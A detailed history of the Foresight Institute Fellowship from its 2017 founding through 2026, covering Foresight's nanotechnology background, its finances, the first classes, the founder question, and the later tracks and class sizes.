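# The Foresight Institute Fellowship: its founding in 2017 and its history since

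## The Foresight Institute before the fellowship, 1986 to 2016

The Foresight Fellowship is a one-year program of introductions, mentoring and events for scientists and builders early in their careers, who keep their existing work while taking part. The Foresight Institute ("Foresight"), a US nonprofit now in San Francisco, launched the program in 2017 with ten people. Foresight had by then spent most of its roughly thirty years on nanotechnology, mainly through conferences, prizes and weekend gatherings. Those activities are much of the reason a fellowship made sense, and Foresight's finances are the reason it had to be cheap.

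K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded Foresight in Palo Alto, California, in 1986. They were a married couple with MIT degrees who had moved west from the Northeast. According to MIT Technology Review, their stated goal was to organize discussion of the technical and social effects of a change they regarded as a foregone conclusion. Drexler supplied the theory: his popular book *Engines of Creation* came out that spring, and he and Peterson set up Foresight to advance its argument. Peterson did much of the organizing. She coordinated the first big conference in 1989 and was still directing the prizes and running workshops in 2016. (Outside nanotechnology she has the credit for coining the term "open source software.")

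### What the founders meant by nanotechnology

Nanotechnology now usually means making things with dimensions of up to about 100 nanometers, or billionths of a meter. Drexler used the word in a narrower and far more ambitious sense, for machines made of molecules that build other things by putting each atom where a design calls for it.

*Part I* of the Foresight Institute's history of itself traces the idea to a 1959 proposal by the physicist Richard Feynman and a paper that Drexler published in 1981. Living cells already run on molecular machines, many of them proteins, so such machines are clearly possible. The paper proposed that chemists first redesign proteins to hold reactive fragments of molecules in exact positions. Those crude tools would help build better ones, and several generations later the result would be a machine capable of very general construction, which Drexler named an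 assembler. An assembler could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including other assemblers.

A table in the Foresight Institute archives distinguishes molecular nanotechnology from neighboring fields by whether every atom sits in a designed place and whether the maker can control the movement of atoms in three dimensions. Chemistry meets both criteria, but only locally. Microelectromechanical devices, which are tiny moving parts made with chip-making methods, have controlled movement without atomic order. Only molecular nanotechnology is supposed to meet both criteria throughout. But nobody had the training for it. "Mechanical engineers don't design molecules," Foresight's founders wrote in *Looking Forward*, a chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, and molecular scientists seldom design machines. Much of Foresight's work over the next thirty years was an attempt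 to bring those two groups together.

Drexler expected enormous benefits, including cheap access to space and cell-repair machines that could cure nearly all disease, but also enormous dangers, from accidents to arms races and oppression. He did not think a ban would help, because commercial and military competition would keep the work going elsewhere. He instead proposed preparing for the technology with sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, open development by a large consortium, and public "fact forums" in which impartial juries would settle disputed technical claims. These proposals needed an informed public, and the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Think Tank Appoints Scott Mize President* (2004) describes the institute's founding purpose as educating people about a science that few had heard of.

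Many scientists disliked the idea. *Engines of Creation* included a scenario in which swarms of self-copying machines destroy everything around them, the "gray goo problem." By Foresight's own account, this badly put off researchers, who did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. Drexler later replaced the swarms with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, and he made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), the book version of his MIT doctoral thesis. Writing as Foresight's chairman, he argued that molecular machine systems had to be a central priority of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research program. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law allocating $3.7 billion to nanoscale research, but Congress earmarked none of it for molecular manufacturing. That same week, a chemistry journal published letters in which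 the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told Drexler that molecular assembly was impossible.

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, discussed this history in a 2017 review of how young fields grow or fail to grow. Doubts about whether assemblers can work at all may fully explain the lack of funding, but the review also points to the advocates' own conduct. They wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of mainstream chemistry, whose members then excluded them. The reviewer was very unsure how much any of that mattered. Whatever the cause, a graduate student interested in Drexler's program would have had trouble finding grants for it, and probably a supervisor too.

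### Conferences, prizes and weekends

Foresight held its first research conference on October 27–29, 1989. The organizers had booked Stanford, but the Loma Prieta earthquake struck ten days before the opening and they moved the sessions to a hotel in Palo Alto. The Foresight Institute's *1989* puts attendance at 150, all by invitation, from three continents and from employers such as IBM, AT&T Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, John Foster of IBM showed that his group could pin single molecules to a surface, and Drexler outlined a design for an assembler. The program also included economists and people worried about consequences. One attendee afterwards described a gathering of "quality people who wouldn't otherwise meet each other easily," which also describes Foresight's method well.

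Those people already had laboratories. A second conference, in November 1991, was also by invitation, and one of its main aims was to help top researchers find collaborators outside their own fields. Foresight widened its audience in November 1992 with a general conference for entrepreneurs, policymakers, investors and students. Another seventeen technical conferences followed between 1993 and 2014. For about a decade, Foresight often held a day of tutorials before the conference so that researchers could learn the basics of a neighboring discipline. A newcomer could learn a lot that day, but there was no follow-up.

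Foresight gave more sustained attention to its Senior Associates, members who had committed to support the organization for five years. It held small yearly meetings for them, called Gatherings and Vision Weekends, to give each of them information and contacts for their own goals, whether technical, academic, personal or commercial. At the May 1999 meeting, for 200 people, Foresight tried out a structured brainstorming method called the Design Shop. Later Vision Weekends went well beyond nanotechnology, and the one in November 2008 also covered biotechnology, cognitive technology and computing. So Foresight already knew how to help individuals by introducing them to the right people, though it mostly did this for its supporters.

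Since 1993, Foresight has given the Feynman Prize to researchers whose recent work has most advanced the construction of atomically precise products by molecular machines. The first winner, Charles Musgrave, was a doctoral candidate at the California Institute of Technology who had modeled a tool for removing hydrogen atoms from a surface. The next, in 1995, was Nadrian Seeman, a chemistry professor at New York University who had built cubes and other shapes out of DNA. From 1997 Foresight gave two prizes a year, one for theory and one for experiment, and both winners in 2016 were professors. Foresight describes the award as $5,000, an invitation to the ceremony and a technical workshop, and public acknowledgment. A separate Grand Prize of $250,000, for the first team to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, has never had a winner. Both prizes reward finished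 work, so they do little for someone who has an idea but no results.

Foresight's award for students was the Distinguished Student Award. It began as a single grant in 1996 to John Michelsen, a chemistry student at the University of California, Irvine, and became a regular award the next year. In 2012, according to the Foresight Institute, it consisted of $1,000 and a paid trip to one conference. Foresight gave the award fifteen times between 1997 and 2016, to at most one student a year, apparently with a gap from 2008 to 2011.

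In *Foresight's student award-winners go on to great things*, the Foresight analyst James Lewis followed up five early winners and found impressive careers. Phil Collins, the first winner, had his own nanoelectronics group at Irvine. Christopher Love had become an assistant professor at MIT, and Anita Goel had founded a company, Nanobiosym, with several rounds of funding from US defense agencies. These careers are weak evidence that the award helped, because Lewis chose which five to write about, and he says nominations typically came from the field's most prominent researchers, who put forward their most promising students. Such students tend to do well with or without $1,000 from Foresight. The 2012 winner, David Walker, fits this pattern. Northwestern University's *Graduate Student Wins Foresight Institute Award* (2012) presents him as the first Northwestern student to receive the award,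 then lists the Northwestern professors Foresight had already honored. A student at a university without such connections, or whose supervisor thought molecular manufacturing was nonsense, had a much worse chance of winning.

From September 2014 Foresight focused on workshops of two and a half days, using the Design Shop method from 1999. The subjects were programmable matter for energy, atomic precision in medicine, energy again, and, in the autumn of 2016, artificial intelligence for scientific progress. The workshops were more intensive than a conference and gave researchers a real chance to work together, though only briefly.

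Foresight offered no lasting support to a young researcher with an unusual project. Such a person could attend a conference, join a workshop or, with a well-placed supervisor, win the student award, but none of these came with a mentor or a group of peers to stay in touch with through the year. The prizes also covered only nanotechnology, although Foresight's meetings had long since expanded to other subjects.

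### A very small organization

Foresight had little money to fill the gap. The figures below come from ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, which collects the organization's Form 990s, the public tax returns that US nonprofits file each year. For 2010 to 2012, Foresight filed the short version for small organizations.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or loss | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
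| 2010 | $136,880 | $131,233 | $5,647 | $322,001 |
| 2011 | $155,235 | $155,161 | $74 | $300,237 |
| 2012 | $182,511 | $150,780 | $31,731 | $342,830 |
| 2013 | $814,135 | $209,328 | $604,807 | $933,569 |
| 2014 | $223,038 | $308,229 | −$85,191 | $837,061 |
| 2015 | $173,114 | $255,901 | −$82,787 | $739,291 |
| 2016 | $278,578 | $403,089 | −$124,511 | $655,735 |

The unusual jump in 2013 came from gifts, which rose from $175,803 to $761,037, according to the Foresight Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. Foresight named no donor and gave no reason for the increase, but the return limits how much any one private donor could have given. Charities have to report how much of their five-year support comes from large private donors, counting only the part of each donor's giving above 2% of the total. For Foresight, the threshold was about $27,400 and the reported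 excess was $261,590. Even if a single private donor accounted for all of the excess, that donor gave at most about $289,000 over five years, roughly half of the 2013 increase. The rest must have come from other donors or from other public charities, whose gifts the rule excludes.

Foresight did not spend the windfall at once, and its savings rose from $8,080 to $653,980 over the year. It had no employees in 2013. Peterson worked about twenty hours a week for $10,000 a year, and Paul Melnyk, the president, averaged one hour a week without pay. The largest program expense was $79,091 for conferences and public education, followed by $44,036 for policy work. Prizes cost $22,528, of which $21,001 was cash for seven recipients.

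Foresight then lost money for three years, $292,489 in total. Executive pay accounts for a fair share of the losses. ProPublica shows it rising from $10,000 in 2013 to $67,500 in 2014 and $125,084 in 2016. The losses would have used up most of what Foresight owned if it had not received the 2013 gifts. Foresight ended 2016 with enough to cover a little over a year and a half of spending at that year's rate. It could afford to try something new, but not to pay stipends to ten scientists.

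It also had a new president, Scott Mize, who had succeeded Peterson in August 2004. Later presidents included J. Storrs Hall, a researcher and writer on nanotechnology and AI, who was appointed in February 2009 (Foresight Institute, *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President*, 2009). Melnyk was president by 2013, and Julia Bossmann took over in early 2016, after Steve Burgess had served as interim president.

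Bossmann's background was in psychology, neuroscience and management consulting. According to the Foresight Institute's announcement of her appointment, she planned to continue the technical workshops and expand engagement with the public and with scientists. Her talks in 2016 were mostly about artificial intelligence, according to the institute's events list for that year.

Foresight's original subject had its best moment in years in the autumn of 2016, when Sir Fraser Stoddart shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the design and synthesis of molecular machines. He had won Foresight's Feynman Prize for experiment nine years earlier, and the first line of the Foresight Institute's news item on the award linked the two prizes. Foresight could fairly be proud that its judges had recognized important work early. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* also lists David Baker, who won in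 2004 and received a Nobel in 2024. The prizes don't show whether Foresight helped either man do the work, since both were for work already done. Nobody had built an assembler, but a young chemist could now use the phrase "molecular machines" without embarrassment. The subject came first in the title of the Foresight Institute's announcement of its first fellows the next year, *2017 Foresight Fellows Announced in Molecular Machines, Space, Longevity, Artificial Intelligence*.

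## How the fellowship began: the classes of 2017 and 2018

In that announcement, dated March 13, 2017, Foresight introduced ten people as its "inaugural class." It had judged them on technical ability, originality, experience, and potential to affect their technologies "in a big way." It promised each of them personal attention, exposure to opportunities, and mentorship from leaders in their field. Over the year they would also be invited to events, meet other fellows, and work on their skills. Foresight announced no salary, laboratory, or research grant.

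The Foresight Institute Fellowship was unpaid, although science fellowships usually provide money to live on. *Congratulations Foresight Fellows 2017!*, the launch post on the institute's website, describes fellows as "working full-time in their field" while they come to events in the San Francisco Bay Area or join meetings online. This seems to be a description rather than a requirement, but fellows were unlikely to quit their jobs for an unpaid program.

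### Why it took this form

Foresight did not explain why it took only ten fellows, but the reasons were probably money and staff. It spent $453,107 in total in 2017, including about $180,000 on pay, according to ProPublica. Stipends of even $10,000 per fellow would have taken more than a fifth of that total. Introductions cost much less but take staff time, and so small a staff could not have given personal attention to a hundred fellows.

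Foresight justified offering contacts by pointing to its prize to Stoddart. It presented the fellowship as a continuation of such awards, saying that its network and knowledge would speed up the fellows' projects and that it did the most good by spotting big research ideas early. But Stoddart was in his sixties and already a famous chemist when Foresight gave him the Feynman Prize, so his success is no evidence that Foresight can pick out a promising thirty-year-old. The network is a better argument, because after thirty years of conferences Foresight knew many professors, investors and company founders, whom young researchers with odd projects often don't know.

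A much richer program was there to copy. Jim O'Neill, who co-founded the Thiel Fellowship, was among the guests the Foresight Institute listed for a day of public debates in San Francisco in November 2016. The Thiel Fellowship paid young people $100,000 to leave college or skip it. Four months later, Foresight asked its fellows to give up nothing and paid them accordingly. (There is no sign that one program inspired the other.)

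Foresight also wanted people whose technologies were "relatively undervalued in the media." It warned against following hype but did not explain why media coverage should matter. One decent reason is that a subject nobody writes about tends to have fewer funders and fewer senior people to ask for advice, so a single introduction helps more. But press coverage is a crude guide to neglect. Artificial intelligence was already getting plenty of coverage in 2017, even if machine ethics was not.

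The class mixed fields because Foresight wanted the program to get young scientists, engineers and innovators in different emerging technologies to collaborate. Foresight had been mixing disciplines at its conferences since 1989, but some donors may still have needed reassurance. Its staff wrote in *Foresight $45,000 Challenge Grant*, a fundraising letter from the start of December 2017, that nanotechnology was still the primary focus and that the charter allowed the other fields. The variety also had a drawback in a class of ten, since the one fellow in space technology had no classmate in the same field to talk to.

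### Chuyang Cheng and the first class

Six of the ten worked in chemistry, protein engineering or molecular machines. Chuyang Cheng's graduate research was especially close to Foresight's original interests. Cheng studied chemistry as an undergraduate at Peking University and then joined Stoddart's laboratory at Northwestern, where in 2015, as a fourth-year graduate student, he was first author of a paper on an artificial molecular pump. Living cells constantly move molecules with the help of carrier proteins. According to Northwestern University's *Nature Inspires First Artificial Molecular Pump* (2015), Stoddart's group wanted to reproduce what those proteins do with much simpler molecules made in the laboratory, by passing energy from one molecule to another.

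Foresight gave Cheng its Distinguished Student Award for 2015 at its workshop in Palo Alto in May 2016. He had defended his thesis that month and was staying on with Stoddart as a postdoctoral researcher. By March 2017, he and Jonathan Barnes were Foresight Fellows. Barnes had also studied with Stoddart and had won the student award for 2013, according to Northwestern University's *Chemist Wins Distinguished Student Award From Foresight Institute* (2016). A third fellow, Christopher Wilmer, also had a doctorate from Northwestern. The Foresight Institute's profile of him, *Molecular Machines*, traces his scientific ambitions to reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

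At least three of the ten therefore came from one university, and Foresight had already given prizes to two of them, so the term "early identification" is somewhat overstated. In Foresight's defense, few laboratories were building molecular machines, and Stoddart's was the best known. The student award had also come with no follow-up, whereas the fellowship gave Cheng another year of contact.

It is less clear what Cheng needed from that year. He already had a Nobel laureate as his supervisor, and he was still in the same group when the Foresight Institute profiled him at the end of the year. Two other fellows profiled with him seem more likely to have benefited from help. Michael Skuhersky, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was trying to emulate a simple brain that would respond to stimuli exactly as the real animal does. Cosmo Mielke analyzed brain scans of Alzheimer's patients at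 the University of California, San Francisco, and had founded a nonprofit project, Infino.me, to study aging with data that people collect about themselves. Research like that has fewer obvious funders and senior colleagues than chemistry, so a mentor and introductions could plausibly matter more.

By December 2017, Foresight had paired the fellows with professors and researchers as mentors. Most fellows had also attended at least one of its two workshops that year, on artificial intelligence for nanotechnology in May and on atomic precision for longevity in September. At the workshops, Foresight filmed fellows talking about their work and their appreciation of the program. The videos were useful to the fellows as publicity and to Foresight for raising money. Some fellows also spoke that December at the Vision Weekend, the first in about a decade.

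Barnes got the most responsibility. He was by then a chemistry professor at Washington University in St. Louis, where he chaired Foresight's workshop on molecular machines in May 2018. Stoddart was honorary chair, and the two presented that year's Feynman Prizes. Running a meeting with a Nobel laureate gives a young professor standing, and Foresight gained a chair with a university behind him. Foresight later referred to both men as "former fellows," although Stoddart was in neither class. It generally used the word "fellow" loosely. The computer scientist Mark S. Miller, for example, was a "Senior Fellow," a separate position.

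### The second class

The Foresight Institute (2018) advertised the next ten places in a press release on February 17, 2018, with the same four criteria and a deadline three days later. *We're thrilled to open up applications for the 2018 Foresight Fellowship*, a notice on the institute's website, gave the first deadline as February 28. Even with the later deadline, anyone who learned of the program from the press release had less than two weeks to apply, which favored people who already followed Foresight. Foresight later described the number and quality of applications as overwhelming but did not say how many it received, so outsiders cannot calculate how selective the program was.

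| Field of fellowship | Class of 2017 | Class of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, proteins and nanotechnology | Jonathan Barnes, Chuyang Cheng, Kimberly Hamad-Schifferli, Eva-Maria Strauch, Berhane Temelso, Christopher Wilmer | Sergei Kalinin, Nusrat Sanghamitra, Damien Sluysmans, Grigory Tikhomirov |
| Artificial intelligence | Nell Watson (machine ethics) | Ryan Carey, Edgar Andres Ochoa, Bharath Ramsundar, Peter Scheyer, Roman Yampolskiy |
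| Longevity | Cosmo Mielke | None (Ochoa's subject was AI for life extension) |
| Mind uploading | Michael Skuhersky | None |
| Space | Eric Hinterman | None |
| Blockchain governance | None | Jane Lippencott |

The number of AI fellows rose from one to five in one year. Foresight had said it would consider any field, but in its notice it especially welcomed nanotechnology, longevity, cybersecurity, blockchains (shared digital ledgers, best known from cryptocurrencies), AI, and artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Space and mind uploading were not on the list, and neither had a fellow in 2018.

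The staff's interests had been moving in the same direction. During 2017 Foresight held a meeting on AGI timelines and policy, and Miller, Peterson and their colleague Allison Duettmann wrote a paper on the risks of AGI, nanotechnology and cyberattacks. In the press release for the second class, Foresight still said it preferred technologies undervalued in the media. That preference is hard to reconcile with inviting blockchain projects two months after bitcoin's price had come close to $20,000 amid widespread newspaper coverage.

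The five AI fellows did several kinds of work. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was the only one with "safety" in his fellowship title, though Carey also worked on AI safety. Ramsundar's title combined AI with blockchains. Scheyer, a cybersecurity specialist, was the fellow in "Corporate Artificial General Intelligence." Some people argue that corporations are already a kind of artificial intelligence, since they pursue their own goals and the law treats them as persons. If so, the long history of trying to keep corporations in line with human interests might hold lessons for AI. Foresight held an afternoon seminar on this idea in April 2018, where Scheyer spoke alongside Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive.

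Four places still went to nanotechnology researchers, and Foresight continued to describe support for them as essential to its historical mission. The Foresight Institute's *July 2018 Update* (2018) highlighted two of the four. Tikhomirov, at the California Institute of Technology, built structures from DNA and had published in *Nature* on large arrays of DNA origami, which is DNA folded into planned shapes. Sanghamitra had founded CyCa OncoSolutions, a company in India whose molecules carry cancer drugs and other cargo through cell membranes.

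The second class also appears to have been more senior. Among the 2017 fellows, Skuhersky was a student, Cheng was a postdoctoral researcher and Mielke was a data scientist with a doctorate. Barnes and Wilmer were new professors; Wilmer had finished his doctorate in 2013, according to the Wilmer Lab, and had already co-founded a company. These five were all early in their careers, but Hamad-Schifferli, an engineering professor in Boston, was further along. In the 2018 class, Tikhomirov was a senior postdoctoral researcher, Yampolskiy had tenure and Kalinin had spent well over a decade at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Foresight's launch post had referred to "young" scientists, but the four criteria included "experience" and did not include age or career stage.

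### Who founded it

Documents from the time don't clearly show who started the fellowship. People often credit Duettmann, who later became Foresight's president, but the documents don't support this.

Foresight quoted Steve Burgess as president, in almost identical words, in its press releases of March 2017 and February 2018. On its Form 990s for both years, however, it listed Julia Bossmann as president and Burgess as treasurer. The 2017 listing is easy to explain, because the form covers anyone who held office at any point in the year. Bossmann was president at the debates in November 2016, and her pay fell from $61,946 in 2016 to $30,025 in 2017, as one would expect if she left partway through the year. Burgess was an obvious replacement because he had been interim president before her, and Foresight had kept him on as chief operating officer when it appointed her.

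The 2018 entry looks like a mistake. Foresight paid Bossmann nothing that year, and Burgess signed its December letter to supporters, *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018), as president. Whoever filled in the forms may have copied the list of officers from one year to the next, since the surname of the secretary, Chip Morningstar, has the same extra "t" on every return from 2016 to 2020. Burgess was almost certainly running Foresight when it announced both classes.

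The fellowship may not have been his idea, since organizations quote their presidents in press releases regardless of who did the work. Foresight had chosen its first ten fellows by mid-March 2017, so it probably did some of the planning over the winter, perhaps while Bossmann was still in charge. Maya Lockwood, the director of engagement, was a press contact for the launch. Peterson ran the technical workshops that the fellows attended.

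Duettmann is a plausible candidate too, because she was Foresight's program manager by November 2016, and a program manager might well propose a fellowship or end up running one. The Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, her current official biography, gives 2015 as the year she joined, but the Lifeboat Foundation's *Allison Duettmann, M.S* places her at a different firm, Z_punkt The Foresight Company, in 2016. She may have held both jobs at once, or one of the dates may be wrong. By early 2018 she was doing research and coordinating the technical programs, according to SXSW's *Allison Duettmann*, a speaker biography from the festival in Austin where she gave a workshop on AI safety that March. Foresight called her an AI safety researcher that spring and "Researcher & next President" in December. The 2019 tax return lists her as research director.

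Duettmann's official biographies don't say that she founded the fellowship. In an earlier version of the Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, she "founded" the website Existential Hope, "co-initiated" a grant program and two prizes, and "directs" the fellowships. That sentence distinguishes what she founded from what she directs, so it would have been the natural place to mention founding the fellowship if she had done so. In the current version, she leads the fellowships. The program description from Foresight's tax return for 2023, reproduced on the website Impala, credits the 2017 launch to the institute and to no individual.

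These announcements, returns and biographies do not identify who proposed the fellowship or who ran it in its first year. They do show that Foresight launched it in 2017, when Burgess was president and Duettmann was on the staff.

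## How the fellowship grew and changed, 2019 to 2026

After the first two classes, Foresight began sorting applicants into fixed tracks and accepted many more of them, until the number of fellows dropped in 2024. Its yearly revenue grew about twentyfold between 2018 and 2024, but the number of fellows did not rise and fall closely with it.

### The tracks

In an undated call for applications, probably from early in this period, the Foresight Institute had usual categories but promised to "consider relevant alternatives." It invited fellows to events but didn't mention any groups. For the class of 2021, the institute was stricter and took applications in four tracks, which it had chosen to match its program groups. These were standing online groups, later called seminar groups, in which researchers on one subject meet and present their work.

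This was a sensible fix for the problem of the lone space fellow in 2017, because each fellow now had a group of specialists to join, whoever else was in the class. Fellows could still work between fields. The Foresight Institute made Stephen Malina its 2021 fellow in "Machine Learning for Virus & Protein Design" and JJ Ben-Joseph its fellow in biosecurity and artificial intelligence. Both could presumably have applied in either biotechnology or computer science.

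In its call for the class of 2023, the Foresight Institute added a fifth track, on neurotechnology that improves cognition. The call still announced "four categories" above the list of five, probably because the new track was added to the old text. The program had covered the subject before, as Michael Skuhersky was a fellow in mind uploading in 2017.

The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Fellowship*, the program's web page in December 2026, has the same five subjects but different priorities within them.

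| Subject | Call for the class of 2021 | Program page, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Molecular machines: atomically precise applications in energy, agriculture and materials | Molecular 3D printing; software for simulating and modeling molecules |
| Longevity | Health extension: preventative and rejuvenating technologies | Automated research and laboratories; reversible biostasis; "healthcare 3.0" |
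| AI | Intelligent cooperation: computing, cryptography and AI that help humans and "emerging intelligences" cooperate | Secure AI: computer security; automating alignment; secure multiagent systems |
| Existential hope | Positive visions of the future and solutions to humanity's biggest challenges | Worldbuilding; strategic foresight; existential opportunity and security; radical progress; technological alignment |
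| Neurotechnology | No track | Brain-computer interfaces; whole brain emulation; AI informed by neuroscience |

Biostasis means pausing the biological processes of an organ or a whole body so that doctors can restart them later. Whole brain emulation means running a working copy of a brain as software. "Healthcare 3.0" is a vaguer term, which the Foresight Institute (2024) explained as making health and lifespan extension accessible. Healthcare 3.0 and biostasis were two of the five themes at a longevity workshop in 2024, so the priorities for fellows still seem to follow Foresight's other programs, as the tracks did in 2021. The priorities also involve much more software than before, even in nanotechnology and longevity.

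### Space

The history of the space track is less clear. The calls for 2021 and 2023 did not include it, but the Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023), a report on the third quarter, lists space among five areas with at least ten fellows each. That November, the Foresight Institute thanked its 2023 fellows in six tracks, including space. Space therefore became a track in 2023 at the latest, apparently for a class that had applied under a call without it. Foresight may still have considered alternatives to the listed tracks, or it may have sorted the fellows again after accepting them.

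Two members of that class show how broad the track was. Ekaterina Ilin studied the magnetic surfaces of stars, which affect whether life could survive on the planets around them. Patrick Finley worked on a competition in which college teams build rockets that land themselves.

Foresight has since been inconsistent about the space track. In June 2025 it described the fellowship without mentioning space. The current page lists space among the fellows' fields but gives no priorities for it. *Foresight Fellowship Q&A*, an invitation to an online session about the 2027 fellowship, includes space among the eligible fields and leaves out existential hope. Space engineers can evidently apply, but they get less guidance than other applicants about what Foresight wants.

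### From intelligent cooperation to secure AI

The Foresight Institute's label for its AI track changed from "intelligent cooperation" to "secure AI" in several steps. The calls for 2021 and 2023 used "intelligent cooperation," and Duettmann's speaker biography for CoinDesk's Consensus conference in 2023, presumably supplied by the institute, still lists her as director of a group of that name. In November 2023 the track was called "Computation." By June 2025 the fellowship page listed it as "AI," but on June 27 the institute announced a "Secure AI Tech Tree," using its term for a roadmap of a field and its unsolved problems. *Foresight Fellowship (2027)*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board with a deadline of July 31, 2026, includes secure AI among the fellowship's focus areas. The class of 2027 may be the first to have applied under that name.

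The idea behind "intelligent cooperation" was that people who don't trust each other can still work together if their computers are secure enough, and that the same methods might later work between people and AI systems. About sixty people, including Jan Leike of OpenAI, attended Foresight's workshop on the subject in July 2023. They discussed several problems, some of which would exist without advanced AI: hidden backdoors in machine-learning models, secure personal assistants, reliable identity systems, hardware security, and how to prevent several AI systems from colluding.

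"Secure AI" covers much of the same subject matter. On its home page in July 2026, the Foresight Institute still described the area as using computer science, cryptography and security to improve cooperation "across humans and ultimately AIs." The main addition to the fellowship's list is automating alignment, which means using AI systems to do some of the research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Foresight had already extended its grants to automated research in support of safe AGI in late 2024. Cryptography is no longer on the fellowship's short list, though a cryptographer could easily fit under computer security or multiagent systems, in which many AI programs interact.

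### How many fellows

The class grew from ten fellows in 2018 to at least sixty in 2023. The figures for the years between are unclear, so the growth may have been gradual or sudden.

Foresight gave three different figures for its fellows in 2023. The count was "more than 75" in the third-quarter report and 78 in the November newsletter. The newsletter refers to "our 2023 cohort," so 78 is meant as the size of one class, not a running total. But in a fundraising appeal on the forum LessWrong at about the same time, Foresight said it had supported sixty. The appeal and the third-quarter report list the same five areas (biotechnology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, space and AI), so the appeal's lower figure is probably not due to leaving out the existential hope fellows.

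The acceptance rates for 2024 also conflict, at 30% in the newsletter and 9% in the appeal. According to the appeal, the rate was 30% for 2023 and fell because the number of applicants had doubled while Foresight had "less capacity to support them."

The appeal is almost certainly right about this. Foresight later reported that it had supported 43 fellows in 2024. If those 43 were 30% of the applicants, about 143 people applied, and if applications had doubled, only about 72 applied the year before. That is too few to produce 78 fellows, and even 60 fellows would mean that Foresight accepted most applicants. If the 30% belongs to 2023 instead, 60 to 78 fellows would imply 200 to 260 applications that year and 400 to 520 the next, and 9% of those is 36 to 47, a range that includes the reported 43.

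The calculation assumes that the 43 were the class of 2024, that nearly all of them came through the open application, and that applications had doubled. Foresight claimed "200% more applications than last year" in its third-quarter report, which strictly means three times as many, but people often write "200% more" when they mean twice as many.

The number of fellows probably did fall from 2023 to 2024, and Foresight expected it to. Foresight attributed the low acceptance rate to limited capacity and did not announce a decision to shrink the program. Because the number for 2023 is uncertain, the drop could be 17 fellows or 35.

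Foresight had also begun to support "prodigy fellows" aged 13 to 21. Applications in that category had tripled for 2024, though it could not support most of them. At the other end of the career range, its fellowship news in November 2023 began with two op-eds by Bill Halal, a professor emeritus at George Washington University. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Chemist selected as a 2023 fellow of the Foresight Institute* describes the fellowship as support for early-career researchers, and Foresight itself now uses that term, but it has evidently applied the term broadly.

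### Money and capacity

ProPublica's collection of Foresight's tax returns shows how quickly the organization grew over the same years.

| Year | Fellows | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | $454,996 | $453,107 | $1,889 |
| 2018 | 10 | $430,270 | $479,059 | −$48,789 |
| 2019 | Unclear | $512,846 | $478,215 | $34,631 |
| 2020 | Unclear | $501,957 | $402,505 | $99,452 |
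| 2021 | Unclear | $1,599,886 | $1,048,841 | $551,045 |
| 2022 | Unclear | $2,404,522 | $1,966,829 | $437,693 |
| 2023 | 60 or 78 | $3,557,013 | $2,623,084 | $933,929 |
| 2024 | 43 | $9,356,634 | $3,749,519 | $5,607,115 |

Most of the growth came from donations, which rose from $476,080 in 2020 to about $8 million in 2024. The extra money probably helped the fellowship grow from ten fellows to sixty or more, because Foresight could pay for staff to run the program and for fellows to travel to conferences.

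The $9.36 million did not affect the size of the 2024 class, because Foresight had chosen that class in 2023. That year it wrote of an "unpredictable budget," and in the LessWrong appeal it described its fellowship, workshops and AI safety grants for 2024 as "oversubscribed and funding-constrained."

The appeal seems odd because Foresight finished 2023 with a surplus of more than $900,000. The AI safety grants may account for much of that surplus. Foresight launched them in August 2023 with a budget of $1 million and had made only three by the time of the appeal. The first two came to $122,682. If donors had already paid in the full million, most of it was unspent at the end of the year, and Foresight could not properly have used it for fellows. The appeal was also for a more expensive fellowship, with small seed grants for fellows' projects, so the program could have been short of money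 for its plans even while Foresight as a whole was doing well.

Staff time is another likely limit. Foresight's total pay, including officers' pay, was about four times as high in 2023 as in 2018, while the number of fellows was six to eight times as high. By then, employees were also running more events and managing the new grants. Mentoring and introductions take staff time, which a large gift earmarked for research grants does not pay for. This is an inference from the totals, since Foresight did not say which kind of capacity it lacked.

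In 2024 Foresight gave out $1.5 million in AI safety grants, 40% of its spending that year. It spent less than half of its revenue. It may have saved some of the rest for later grants, because in June 2025 it invited proposals for $5 million a year in funding. This growth in funding could have paid for more fellows from 2025 on, but it is unclear whether it did. The fellowship page has a filter for year but no totals for the classes of 2025 and 2026.

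Foresight had not announced a class of 2027 on that page by early December 2026. This doesn't mean that anything is wrong, because Foresight also finished "weeks of reviewing and interviews" for the class of 2024 but didn't publish the names until a later quarter. Applications for the class of 2021 closed on November 30. By the summer of 2023 Foresight had moved the deadline to July 31, according to its *Foresight July Newsletter*, and it used the same date for the classes of 2026 and 2027. For the 2027 program, 119 people signed up for the half-hour Q&A.

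### Changes of leadership

Foresight called Duettmann its "next President" in December 2018, but she seems to have taken the job more than a year later. The 2020 tax return lists both her and Burgess as president, which suggests that she succeeded him during that year, but it doesn't give a date. Burgess received $43,000 in 2020, almost exactly what he had received for all of 2019, so he either left the presidency late in the year or stayed on in another role. From 2021 Duettmann was the only president, and her title changed to CEO on the 2023 return.

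Foresight changed presidents in the same year that it opened applications for the class of 2021, so either president, or someone else, could have chosen the four tracks. The neurotechnology and space tracks, the class of sixty or more, and most of the revenue growth came during Duettmann's presidency, so she deserves some credit for the expansion, whoever had the original idea for the fellowship in 2017.

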